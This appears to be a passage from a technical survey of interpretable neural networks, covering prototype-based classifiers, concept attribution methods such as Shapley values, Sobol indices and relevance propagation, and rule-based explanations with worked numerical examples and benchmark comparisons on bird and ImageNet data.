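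With δ = 0.1, a prototype may move by at most about 5 per cent of its distance from the patch, and with ten prototypes per class the gap must be at least 14.7. Even with δ close to zero, the required gap is 13.9, so the theorem covers only very confident answers. It also assumes that the weights between a prototype and other classes are 0, while in ProtoPNet they are −0.5 during the first projection. The theorem makes it plausible that small moves do little harm, but a builder still has to measure accuracy after projection.

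In the last stage, the image network and the prototypes stay fixed, and training adjusts only the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to, which start at −0.5, towards zero. The explanations are then easier to follow because they rely less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it has no woodpecker's head".

### Shared prototypes and better patches

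Many bird species have black wings, so giving each species its own prototypes produces near-duplicates. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models, describes several remedies. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes from different classes, ProtoPool lets classes draw on a common pool, and ProtoTree arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree. A shared prototype can stand for black wings in general. Nobody yet knows how to find the best number of prototypes. Using fewer makes the list easier to read but can leave out meaningful parts.

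PIP-Net (2023) is designed to keep patches that look alike to people from matching different prototypes. Class labels alone do little to prevent this, so PIP-Net first trains without labels. This stage creates two altered versions of each photo and trains the network to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. The network then learns a few positive weights that link prototypes to classes. If no prototype matches a photo, all class scores stay near zero, so the network can abstain.

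*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compared designs by purity, the share of a prototype's matching patches that overlap with the same body part. On CUB test photos, PIP-Net scored 0.93 and ProtoPNet 0.46. But PIP-Net normally uses a 28 by 28 grid, and a version with the standard 7 by 7 grid scored only 0.34. Much of its advantage therefore seems to depend on the finer grid and on adapting the image network to it. PIP-Net also omits projection, so its prototypes need not match any training patch.

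Other designs use vision transformers, which compute one vector per patch of the photo. ProtoQuant works with both transformers and convolutional networks and leaves the image network unchanged. It learns a list of typical patch vectors, called codes, much as k-means clustering does, but with cosine similarity. A code therefore resembles the average of a cluster more than any one patch. There are typically ten times as many codes as classes. Finally, ProtoQuant learns positive weights from codes to classes.

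### When prototypes collapse onto one part

No term in ProtoPNet's loss compares two prototypes of the same class. The cluster cost requires only one of them to be close to a patch, and the classification error falls when any of them scores higher on photos of the class. All ten can therefore match the most distinctive part of the bird. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a class in which six of the ten prototypes matched nearly identical wing patterns, so an explanation with ten entries contains far fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence.

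*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this prototype collapse to neural collapse, the tendency of a class's activation vectors to converge on their average late in training. If every patch vector of a class converged on one point, all the prototypes would converge there too. Full convergence is an idealisation, since a network whose patch vectors were all identical could not tell a goldfinch's wing from the branch behind it, but partial convergence could still draw the prototypes together.

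Their design, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), keeps the prototypes of each class at right angles to one another. If the columns of a matrix U are the class's prototypes, then

UᵀU = I,

where I is the identity matrix. The set of all matrices with this property is known as the Stiefel manifold, and each training step ends with a correction that returns U to it. The match between a prototype u and a patch vector f is (u · f)². Each prototype also has a weight, and a penalty can reduce the weights of unneeded prototypes to exactly zero.

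Prototypes at right angles to each other can still match the same place. With the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), a patch with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36 and 0.64, and it may be the best match for both. AMP therefore has two further penalties, one on diffuse similarity maps and one on overlapping maps. Removing the right-angle constraint lowered accuracy on CUB from 88.4 to 85.2 per cent and lowered a score for how consistently prototypes match the same body part from 76.8 to 65.0.

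*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes the prototypes before training. Each class has five output channels, and its prototypes are the corresponding coordinate axes, such as (1, 0, 0, …). In every cell of the grid, the shares of all the channels add up to 1, so five channels that peak in the same cell can average at most 0.2 there, while in five separate cells each can approach 1. The class score is also highest when the evidence is spread evenly over the class's five channels.

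The team measured collapse by counting how many different cells a class's five prototypes peak in. The score is 0 per cent if all five peak in different cells and 100 per cent if they all peak in the same one, so five prototypes in two cells score 75 per cent. On CUB, the average was 1.7 per cent with the competition and 77.3 per cent without it. However, prototypes that peaked in five neighbouring cells on one wing would also score 0, so the result doesn't show that the prototypes match five different body parts.

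In Lin and Wright's design, DAPL, each class has ten prototypes, and each prototype has its own attention head. Separate heads can still learn the same feature, so DAPL also penalises similarity between a head's output and the prototypes of other heads. Another penalty uses outlines of the birds to discourage matches with the background.

They scored diversity from 0 to 1, with higher scores for prototypes that spread evenly over body parts and do not overlap. ProtoPNet scored 0.152, DAPL without the background penalty 0.277, and the full version 0.427. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the background penalty, which relies on outlines that CUB provides but many datasets lack.

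DAPL keeps projection, but AMP and OPAL do not. AMP looks up the best-matching training patch afterwards as an illustration. OPAL compares a photo with a prototype by reading the value of one channel, and its pictures show patches that activate that channel. AMP and OPAL produce more varied evidence, but they lose the direct link to a stored case that distinguished ProtoPNet from an ordinary network with illustrated channels.

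### Accuracy on birds

In the original experiments, Chen and colleagues cropped the CUB photos to the bird. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same lower layers, or backbone. With VGG19 it was more accurate, at 78.0 per cent compared with 75.1. With three backbones, ProtoPNet scored 78.0 to 80.2 per cent on cropped photos but 72.7 to 75.7 per cent on full ones. Adding up the class scores of these three models raised accuracy on full photos to 80.8 per cent, but an explanation then has to include the prototypes of all three.

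The table shows results from the 2026 papers. Dashes mark comparisons that the papers do not include.

| Design | Backbone | Photos | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | DenseNet-161 | Cropped to the bird, 448 pixels wide | 84.5% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| DAPL | DenseNet-161 | Cropping not specified | – | 76.1% | 81.7% |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Cropped to the bird, 224 pixels wide | 84.2% | 79.2% | 85.6% |
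| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Random crops in training, 224 pixels wide | 88.4% | – | 87.6% |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small, a transformer | Random crops in training, 224 pixels wide | 86.9% | – | 86.9% |

Only comparisons within a row are reasonably fair, though ProtoPNet's 79.2 per cent in the OPAL row may come from a different backbone. ProtoPNet with DenseNet-161 scores 83.3 per cent in one paper and 76.1 per cent in another. The original figures were 80.1 per cent for cropped photos and 75.7 per cent for full ones, so the DAPL experiments probably used full photos. AMP's larger photos may explain its higher figure.

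The reported accuracy of ordinary networks also varies. ConvNeXt-Tiny scores 84.2 per cent in the OPAL paper and 88.4 in the ProtoQuant paper, a difference three times OPAL's gain over its ordinary network. In Carretero and colleagues' tests, the larger ConvNeXt-Base was less accurate than ConvNeXt-Tiny, and ResNet-50 reached only 72.6 per cent, compared with 84.5 in the ProtoQuant paper. Their claim that OPAL outperforms ordinary networks may therefore depend on how they trained those networks. The results do support the more modest conclusion that a good prototype network can come within a few points of an ordinary one at classifying birds.

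ProtoQuant also comes close to the ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet, which is much more varied. With ResNet-50, Janusz and colleagues report 77.9 per cent, compared with 80.9. But high accuracy can depend on a great many prototypes. On CUB, ProtoQuant scored 87.8 per cent with its full list and 67.2 per cent when each class could use only its ten most heavily weighted prototypes. Further training after this cut restored accuracy to 86.1 per cent. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how readable the explanations are unless we also know how many prototypes are behind each decision.

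### Editing a trained model

A user who sees a prototype of a watermark or a patch of sky will want to remove that prototype. Setting its final weight to zero can reduce accuracy, and retraining the whole network is slow. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, instead search among models that are nearly as good as the original. These models form a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss stays below a chosen limit.

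Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the image network and the prototypes fixed and varies only the final weights. Each prototype may count only towards its own class. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that stay below the limit form an ellipsoid around w*. Removing a prototype means keeping only the part of the ellipsoid where its weight is zero. If no such part exists, the method reports that the model cannot do without the prototype.

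Suppose a model has two prototypes with best weights of 1 and 1, and changing the weights by a and b raises the loss by a² + ab + b². The set includes models whose loss rises by at most 0.8. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second unchanged raises the loss by 1, which is too much. Also raising the second weight to 1.5 reduces the rise to 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is within the limit. In a real example, removing one bird prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

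To test Proto-RSet, the team added coloured squares to the training photos of 100 bird species, so that the network learned prototypes of the squares. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove these prototypes, and each removed about 81 on average. Proto-RSet needed 2.1 minutes of computing per person and lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. Setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero lowered it by 6.4 points. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network, took 94 minutes, and its effect on accuracy varied widely.

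In a second test, Donnelly and colleagues reduced a skin-lesion model from 21 prototypes to 12, and its accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The method blocked the removal of one further prototype that seemed irrelevant. When the team removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. The warning was useful, but it also shows that new final weights cannot repair a model that depends heavily on a misleading prototype. The method can add randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes, but it does not change the image network that produces their vectors.

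### Typical sentences and phrases

For text, a prototype can stand for a whole document, a sentence or a phrase. ProSeNet, which Yao Ming and colleagues published in 2019, compares whole sequences. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and produces one vector for it. The text's similarity to a prototype is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between their vectors, so squared distances of 0.1 and 2 give similarities of 0.90 and 0.14. As in ProtoPNet, projection ties each prototype to a training example. To remove irrelevant details, ProSeNet can shorten a prototype to the words that matter most for the similarity. For example, a prototype for negative hotel reviews might be shortened from "We stayed two nights and the room was far too expensive" to "room far too expensive".

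ProtoTEx, a 2022 design by Anubrata Das and colleagues, adds prototypes to the language model BART to detect propaganda in news. Each prototype represents a cluster of training sentences, and the user sees the sentences closest to it. Sentences without propaganda have no typical feature in common, so ProtoTEx uses separate "negative" prototypes for them. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary BART.

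Proto-lm, from 2023, trains a prototype layer together with a language model and uses attention to weight the tokens in the comparison. Two other designs compare prototypes with units smaller than a whole text. ProtoryNet, also from 2023, matches each sentence to its closest prototype and classifies the text from the sequence of matches, which suits a review that praises the staff and then complains about the price. ProtoLens, from 2024, compares prototypes with spans of text within a sentence.

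Smaller units of text are easier to read, but a token's vector in a language model also reflects the text before it, so a highlighted phrase may match a prototype because of words outside the phrase. There is also little research on text prototypes. Only 2 of the 53 papers in Elhadri and colleagues' survey concern text, compared with 42 on images, and the survey lists what a prototype should be in text as an open question.

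## Attributing a decision to concepts and examples

In a prototype network, or a bottleneck with a linear label predictor, each unit's contribution to the class score is its value multiplied by its weight. In most other networks, nonlinear layers lie between the concepts and the output, so the effect of one concept can depend on which others are present. Different reasonable ways of measuring a concept's contribution can then give different numbers.

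### Sensitivity, removal and shares

Suppose a network's score for "zebra" depends on the amounts of two concepts in a photo, stripes (s) and savanna (v), each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.1 + 0.5s + 0.2v + 0.1sv.

The score is 0.1 with neither concept, 0.6 with stripes alone, 0.3 with savanna alone and 0.9 with both. The question is how much each concept contributed to the score of 0.9.

One measure of a concept's contribution is sensitivity, the rate at which the score rises when the photo gains slightly more of the concept. It is 0.6 for stripes and 0.3 for savanna. TCAV uses this kind of measure, although its score keeps only the sign. Sensitivity is misleading when a score levels off. If the zebra score stopped rising once s passed 0.5, the sensitivity of a fully striped photo would be zero, even though its score would fall sharply without the stripes.

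Another way to measure a concept's contribution is by how much the score falls when the concept is removed. Without stripes the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a loss of 0.6, and without savanna it falls to 0.6, a loss of 0.3. These losses add up to 0.9, but the two concepts together raised the score by only 0.8. Adding stripes alone to a photo that has neither concept raises the score by 0.5, and adding savanna alone raises it by 0.2. These gains add up to 0.7, which is 0.1 too little. The term 0.1sv causes both discrepancies, because removal counts it twice and addition leaves it out.

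A third answer divides the actual rise of 0.8 into shares. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a concept's effect over every order in which the concepts could be added. Stripes add 0.5 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so their share is 0.55. Savanna adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the remaining 0.25.

### Completeness and Shapley values

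Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply Shapley values to a whole set of concepts and a whole dataset. They worry that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain a network's predictions, so they first measure how much a set of concepts can explain.

For each part of an input, such as a patch of a photo or ten consecutive words of a review, they take the dot product of its activation vector with each concept's direction and set values below a threshold to zero. A small additional network then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from these concept values alone. The original upper layers, which stay fixed, compute the answer from the rebuilt activations. The completeness score is

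η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

If a two-class network is right 90 per cent of the time and can be right 80 per cent of the time using only the concepts, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* suggests labeling more concepts when the score is too low. Yeh and colleagues add that a high score for concepts that make no sense to people may mean the network uses something hard to explain.

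Kůr and colleagues point out that the completeness score compares accuracy on the true labels, not the outputs. If a network and its concept-based copy were each wrong on a different 10 per cent of inputs, they would disagree on 20 per cent, but the score would still be 1.

A concept also scores well if it correlates with the right answers. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept and two possible predictions. The main term of the score is then the accuracy of guessing the network's more common prediction for inputs with the concept and its more common prediction for inputs without it. Suppose half the photos show grass, and the network outputs "zebra" for 90 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the rest. The guesses are right 85 per cent of the time, whether the network uses the grass or only the animals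 standing on it.

To divide the completeness score among m concepts, Yeh and colleagues define ConceptSHAP as

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S and i) − η(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The factorials give each set the weight it has when all orders of adding the concepts are equally likely. Shapley values are the only division with four properties:

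- the shares add up to the completeness of the full set;
- two concepts with the same effect on every set get equal shares;
- a concept that never changes the completeness gets zero;
- if the measure is a weighted sum of two others, the shares are the same weighted sum.

This method gives credit to concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Knowing only one concept is no better than guessing, so each has a completeness of 0 alone, while the pair has a completeness of 1. Each concept gets a share of 0.5. A sensitivity test could miss both, because adding either concept raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the other half.

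The drawback is the amount of computing required. One experiment on animal photos used 53 concepts, which form about nine quadrillion sets, and the definition requires a separate rebuilding network for each set. With so many concepts, the shares have to be estimated.

Yeh and colleagues also search for concept directions that maximise completeness, while keeping each direction close to real patches and different from the others. They tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. People who looked at the patches closest to each discovered direction recognised all five relevant shapes, compared with three for ACE, which clusters image segments. Only eight people judged each method.

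On film reviews, four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The team then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the network's average output. Before the additions, the average was 0.516 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average output with added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
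| not, too, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfect, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Phrases like "awful" lowered the output far more than phrases with "not", yet the concept behind "not" has the larger share. The team suggests that the "not" concept helps identify mildly negative reviews that the harsher concept misses. A concept can therefore have a strong effect wherever it appears and still add little to what the other concepts already explain. The four shares sum to 0.90 instead of 0.97, which suggests that they are approximate.

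### Importance as variance

Fel and colleagues chose another measure for CRAFT, the method that factorises activations into non-negative amounts of each concept. They object that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and that directional derivatives become noisier the farther a layer lies from the output. Instead of a slight change, they use large random ones. They multiply each concept's amount by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation vector and compute the output. After many repetitions, they calculate the total Sobol index of each concept:

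Sobol index = average variance when only this concept varies / variance when all concepts vary.

In the zebra example, the variance is 0.0305 when both amounts vary evenly between 0 and 1. It averages 0.0253 when only the stripes vary and 0.0053 when only the savanna does. The Sobol indices are therefore 0.83 for stripes and 0.17 for savanna. Before rounding, they add up to slightly more than 1 because both include the joint effect of the two concepts. Stripes account for 69 per cent of the Shapley total and savanna for 31 per cent. The Sobol index makes the stronger concept look more dominant than the Shapley values do because variance grows with the square of an effect. The index also has no sign, so a concept that lowers the zebra score can have the same index as one that raises it.

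To compare this ranking with TCAV's, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and recorded how fast the class score fell. They also rebuilt the activations from the most important concepts and recorded how fast the score rose. Over more than 100,000 images, the score fell and rose faster with the Sobol ranking. This is good evidence about which concepts matter when they are missing, but the test favours the Sobol index because the index is also computed by reducing concepts. *FACE* (2025), which presents a newer method for discovering concepts, keeps the Sobol index for the same reason.

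CRAFT also maps where each concept appears in an image. This requires the gradient of a concept's amount with respect to the pixels, but the amount comes from an optimisation procedure with many steps. Fel and colleagues avoid tracing every step by using the conditions that the best solution must satisfy, which determine how the solution would shift if the activation vector changed slightly. An ordinary saliency method can then carry the calculation from the activation vector back to the pixels. For the astronaut whom the network classified as a shovel, one map marks the dirt and another marks the trousers.

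### Passing relevance back through one channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), by Achtibat and colleagues, divides up the score that the network computed for one photo. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back one layer at a time. That method splits each neuron's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the neuron's value. If a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs added 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 and 2. The shares in each layer therefore add up to the class score.

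The ordinary method continues to the pixels and produces a single heat map in which all concepts overlap. CRP stops at a chosen layer, sets the amounts of all channels except one to zero, and then continues to the pixels. The resulting map shows where in the image that channel's evidence came from, and its pixels sum to the channel's contribution to the class score.

Achtibat and colleagues show what a channel detects by displaying the image regions where it contributed most to an output. They argue that the usual choice, the images that activate a channel most, can mislead because a strongly active channel may contribute nothing. In one layer, several channels were active on the buttons of both laptops and remote controls. The channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the reverse.

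The ordinary map for the Northern Flicker woodpecker marked the eye and a red stripe on the head, while CRP separated several channels. The example regions for one channel were all red, which suggests that colour mattered. CRP also located evidence for this channel in the tail feathers, which have another red stripe. A channel for dots contributed most, and its evidence lay on the bird's body.

In a second case, a network classified a photo of a safe partly because of a watermark, which activated a channel that detects thin white strokes. When the team switched off the 20 channels that contributed most in that region, the network's confidence fell, but it still recognised the safe. The white-stroke channel also contributed to "mop", "screw" and "can opener" in photos with similar watermarks, and it legitimately helped detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it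 everywhere would therefore harm other classes. The analysis treats each channel as one concept, so the explanation for a polysemantic channel would still mix several concepts.

A map of where a concept appears in an image must be tested separately. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) alters regions of an image and measures how each concept's value changes. On photos of the retina, concepts from a segmentation model were located more accurately, while those from a model that combines images and text responded more faithfully to changes in the blood vessels. The reliability of the explanations thus varied with both the concept and the method.

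### Spotting an unusual combination of concepts

A user cannot tell from a list of contributions whether those contributions are typical. A flamingo score might depend on feathers, red colour and water, and the user would have to look at many other flamingos to find out whether the network usually relies this much on water. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, automate this comparison with prototypical concept-based explanations.

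The method computes the contribution of every channel for each training photo of a class, which turns each photo into a point in a space with one dimension per concept. It then describes the class by a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread. Each centre is a prototype, which here means a typical combination of contributions rather than a typical image part. A class can have several prototypes, such as one for flamingos seen up close and another for flamingos seen from afar. The method illustrates each prototype with the training photo closest to it.

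For a new photo, the user subtracts the centre from the photo's contributions. If a typical flamingo has 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red and 0.1 for water, and a new photo has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, the differences are 0, −0.3 and 0.3, so red contributed less than usual and water more. The density of the mixture at the photo's point measures how unusual the whole combination is, so the system can issue a warning when the density is low, without anyone inspecting the photo.

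Dreyer and colleagues also found faults in ImageNet through the prototypes. The class "tiger cat" contained a cluster of tigers, and "passenger car" contained a cluster of buses. Other prototypes showed cats in cartons, dogs with tennis balls, and lynxes behind fences. The warnings can miss a network's reliance on such objects. If many training photos of lynxes include a fence, reliance on the fence is typical, and a new photo with a fence will not stand out. Users therefore have to examine the prototypes as well as the outliers.

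### Contributions that add up by construction

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build a network in which the concept contributions add up exactly to the class score. Its layers are of a type called B-cos. For an input x and a list of weights w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1),

where cos(w, x) is the cosine similarity and B is a constant. For any given input, this is a weighted sum of the entries of x with no added constant, although the weights depend on x. A stack of such layers is also a weighted sum for that input.

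FaCT has a sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network, also without constants in its encoder. The later layers receive only the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs, so the network computes its decision from the latents. Each logit is the sum of the latents' contributions, and each latent's strength is the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one photo of a school bus, a latent for yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the logit.

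Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, an input entry's contribution may differ from the drop in output when that entry is removed. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine between w and x is 0.6, so a unit outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The effective weights are (0.6, 0), so the first entry contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. But setting the second entry to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, even though that entry contributed nothing.

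Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested how well FaCT's contributions predict the effect of removing a concept. They deleted latents in order of importance, as ranked by FaCT's contributions, saliency or Sobol indices. The top logit and accuracy fell faster with FaCT's ranking than with the other two, especially in earlier layers. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a handful of latents contributed to every decision. FaCT's ranking still did best when the team did not delete these latents.

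FaCT lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet compared with the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. Because all classes share the same latents, FaCT can also show why the network confuses two classes. When the network classified a basketball photo as volleyball, latents for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports.

In a survey, 38 volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated each latent and rated how interpretable the latent was on a five-point scale. They rated the latents well above the channels of an ordinary B-cos network. Some participants also saw maps of the pixel contributions, which raised the ratings of early-layer latents by about half a point. The true gain may be smaller, because the published comparison covers latents that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and low scores tend to rise on a second measurement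 anyway. The survey measured whether people felt they saw a meaning, not whether that meaning was correct.

### Guarantees for existing networks

Most users cannot replace their network with a B-cos network, so Kůr and colleagues ask when contributions in an existing network can be trusted to add up. Their framework covers any method that encodes activation vectors as concept values and decodes those values back into vectors, such as CRAFT and sparse autoencoders. Passing the decoded vector through the upper layers gives a copy of the network, and strictly speaking, all attributions describe this copy.

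Their first result concerns model completeness. Unlike Yeh and colleagues, they measure how closely the best possible function of the concept values could reproduce the network's outputs. With all errors as root mean squares over the inputs, they prove that

completeness error ≤ error of the copy ≤ L × error of the rebuilt vectors.

The first step holds because the copy is one function of the concept values. The second step requires L, the largest factor by which the upper layers can magnify a change in the activation vector, to be finite. If the rebuilt vectors have an error of 0.2 and L is 3, the completeness error is at most 0.6.

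The second result is that, if the decoder and the upper layers together compute a weighted sum plus a constant, a concept's contribution to a single class score is the same whether it is measured by adding the concept, removing it, or multiplying its amount by its sensitivity. The contributions and the constant add up to the copy's score, which differs from the original score only by the error of the copy. This result applies to the common case of a linear decoder at the last layer before the logits, but not to probabilities, because the step from logits to probabilities is not linear.

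For curved functions, the sum can be wrong by at most

M × √(average of ‖C‖⁴),

where ‖C‖ is the length of the list of concept values and M limits how fast the sensitivities can change. In the zebra example M is 0.1, and a photo with both concepts has ‖C‖⁴ = 4, so the limit is 0.2. The actual discrepancy was 0.1, both for adding the concepts and for removing them.

Kůr and colleagues tested the error limits on ResNet-50 with five kinds of encoder and decoder, and all the limits held. The copy's error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth at the stage before that. With a nonlinear decoder, the limit was at least hundreds of times larger than the actual error, too loose to be useful in practice. The limits are therefore informative mainly for linear decoders near the output.

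They also apply regardless of what the concepts mean. An encoder that copied all 2,048 numbers of ResNet-50's last activation vector would rebuild the vector perfectly, and the contributions to each logit would add up exactly, even though they would come from neurons that nobody can name.

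## Rules and counterfactuals stated in concepts

An attribution gives the size of each concept's contribution, but it does not show which concepts were enough for the decision or what change would have reversed it. A rule gives conditions that are enough for an output, such as "if stripes and hooves, then zebra". A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, or of its concepts, that shows whether the output changes too, as in "without stripes, horse".

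In the earlier zebra example, the score was 0.6 with stripes alone, 0.3 with savanna alone and 0.9 with both. The Shapley values were 0.55 for stripes and 0.25 for savanna. Suppose the network outputs "zebra" when the score is above 0.5 and "horse" otherwise. Stripes are then enough for "zebra", and removing the savanna from a photo with both concepts doesn't change the output. With a threshold of 0.7, the network would output "zebra" only when both concepts are present, and removing the savanna would change the output to "horse". The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but the rules and counterfactuals differ.

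### Coverage and precision

Most rules have exceptions, so a user needs to know how often a rule applies and how often it is right. Coverage is the share of inputs that meet the rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those inputs for which the network gives the output named in the rule. The table shows ten invented photos.

| Photo | Stripes | Hooves | Grass | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
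| 1 | yes | yes | yes | zebra |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | zebra |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | zebra |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | zebra |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | okapi |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | tiger |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | horse |
| 8 | no | yes | no | horse |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | zebra |
| 10 | no | no | no | sofa |

Five photos show both stripes and hooves, so the rule "if stripes and hooves, then zebra" has a coverage of 50 per cent. The network outputs "zebra" for four of the five, which gives a precision of 80 per cent. The shorter rule "if stripes, then zebra" covers 60 per cent of the photos with a precision of 67 per cent. Adding grass to the original rule lowers the coverage to 30 per cent and raises the precision to 100 per cent.

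The perfect precision doesn't show that the network uses the grass, and with only three photos it may be luck. The network outputs "zebra" for photo 9, which shows no stripes, so the conditions in a rule can be sufficient without being necessary. Precision compares the rule with the network's output, not with the animal in the photo, so a very precise rule can describe a mistake, such as "if snow, then wolf".

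### Formulas for single neurons

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection from single channel labels to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts from single concepts, adds one at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest intersection over union at each step.

Suppose a channel is active in 100 regions, of which 40 are tennis courts and 40 are baseball fields, and the collection contains 50 regions of each kind. The label "tennis court" has an intersection over union of 40 / 110, or 0.36. The formula "tennis court OR baseball field" scores 80 / 120, or 0.67.

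Mu and Andreas tried this on the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. With formulas of up to ten concepts, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responds to sports fields other than football fields. The score for that channel rose from 0.05 to 0.17, so even the better description matches the channel's activity only loosely.

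They also inspected 128 channels and their formulas by hand, and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31 per cent to at least some unrelated things. Some formulas looked arbitrary because the right word was missing from the list. One channel had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and its images showed that it detects vertical rails, which nobody had annotated.

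For text, Mu and Andreas studied a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The formulas for several neurons described shortcuts. One neuron was active mainly when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it raised the score for "contradiction". The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network was on the inputs that activated that neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the task. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires more than checking for a few words, so a neuron that fits such a check well probably responds to a coincidence in the data.

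The formulas have other limits. For images, Mu and Andreas counted a channel as active only in the top 0.5 per cent of its values. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that such formulas leave out how a neuron behaves at lower values, so they divide the values into several ranges and search for a formula for each. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a search that keeps only a few candidates can miss the best formula, and proposes a search that is guaranteed to find it.

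The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating that their formulas reflect the model's behaviour. However, Mu and Andreas did test this at least indirectly, by using the formulas to predict which inserted words or image patches would change the network's output.

### Features that are enough for a prediction

A formula for a neuron describes what activates it, but the network's output may hardly depend on that neuron. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the output instead. It adds features from the last layer before the logits, in order of their contribution to the predicted class, until that class has the highest logit.

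Suppose the constants in the final layer are 0 for "zebra" and 1.5 for "horse". The strongest feature adds 3 to the zebra logit and 2 to the horse logit, so "horse" still leads by 3.5 to 3. The next feature adds 2 to zebra and 0.5 to horse, which puts "zebra" ahead by 5 to 4. These two features are enough to reproduce the prediction when all the others are set to zero.

The method then turns each selected feature into a yes-or-no statement, or predicate. For a feature with positive activations, the predicate is true when the activation reaches a threshold, the lowest value among the training images of that class for which the method selected the feature. To connect the predicate to something visible, VisionLogic blurs a region of the photo and checks whether the predicate becomes false. If it does, VisionLogic accepts the region as evidence for the feature, and a person compares such regions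 across photos to name the feature.

On ImageNet, a typical prediction of ResNet-50 needed only one feature, and typical predictions of three other networks needed three, four and seven. ResNet-50 doesn't necessarily decide from a single feature, though, because a network doesn't normally run with all its other features at zero. Many features were often active but rarely selected. In one class, a feature's predicate was true for 78 per cent of the images, but the method selected the feature for 10 per cent.

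The predicates are also ambiguous because the features are. One ResNet-50 feature responded to both fox ears and church tops, which share a triangular shape. Geng and colleagues concede that a blurred region is itself unusual, so blurring a fox's ears may make a predicate false because of the blur rather than the loss of the ears.

They tested the explanations with 465 people recruited online. Participants studied photos together with the network's outputs and one kind of explanation, then predicted the outputs for new photos without explanations. The table shows their average accuracy divided by that of people who received no explanations.

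| Task | VisionLogic | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.25 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Otter or beaver | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

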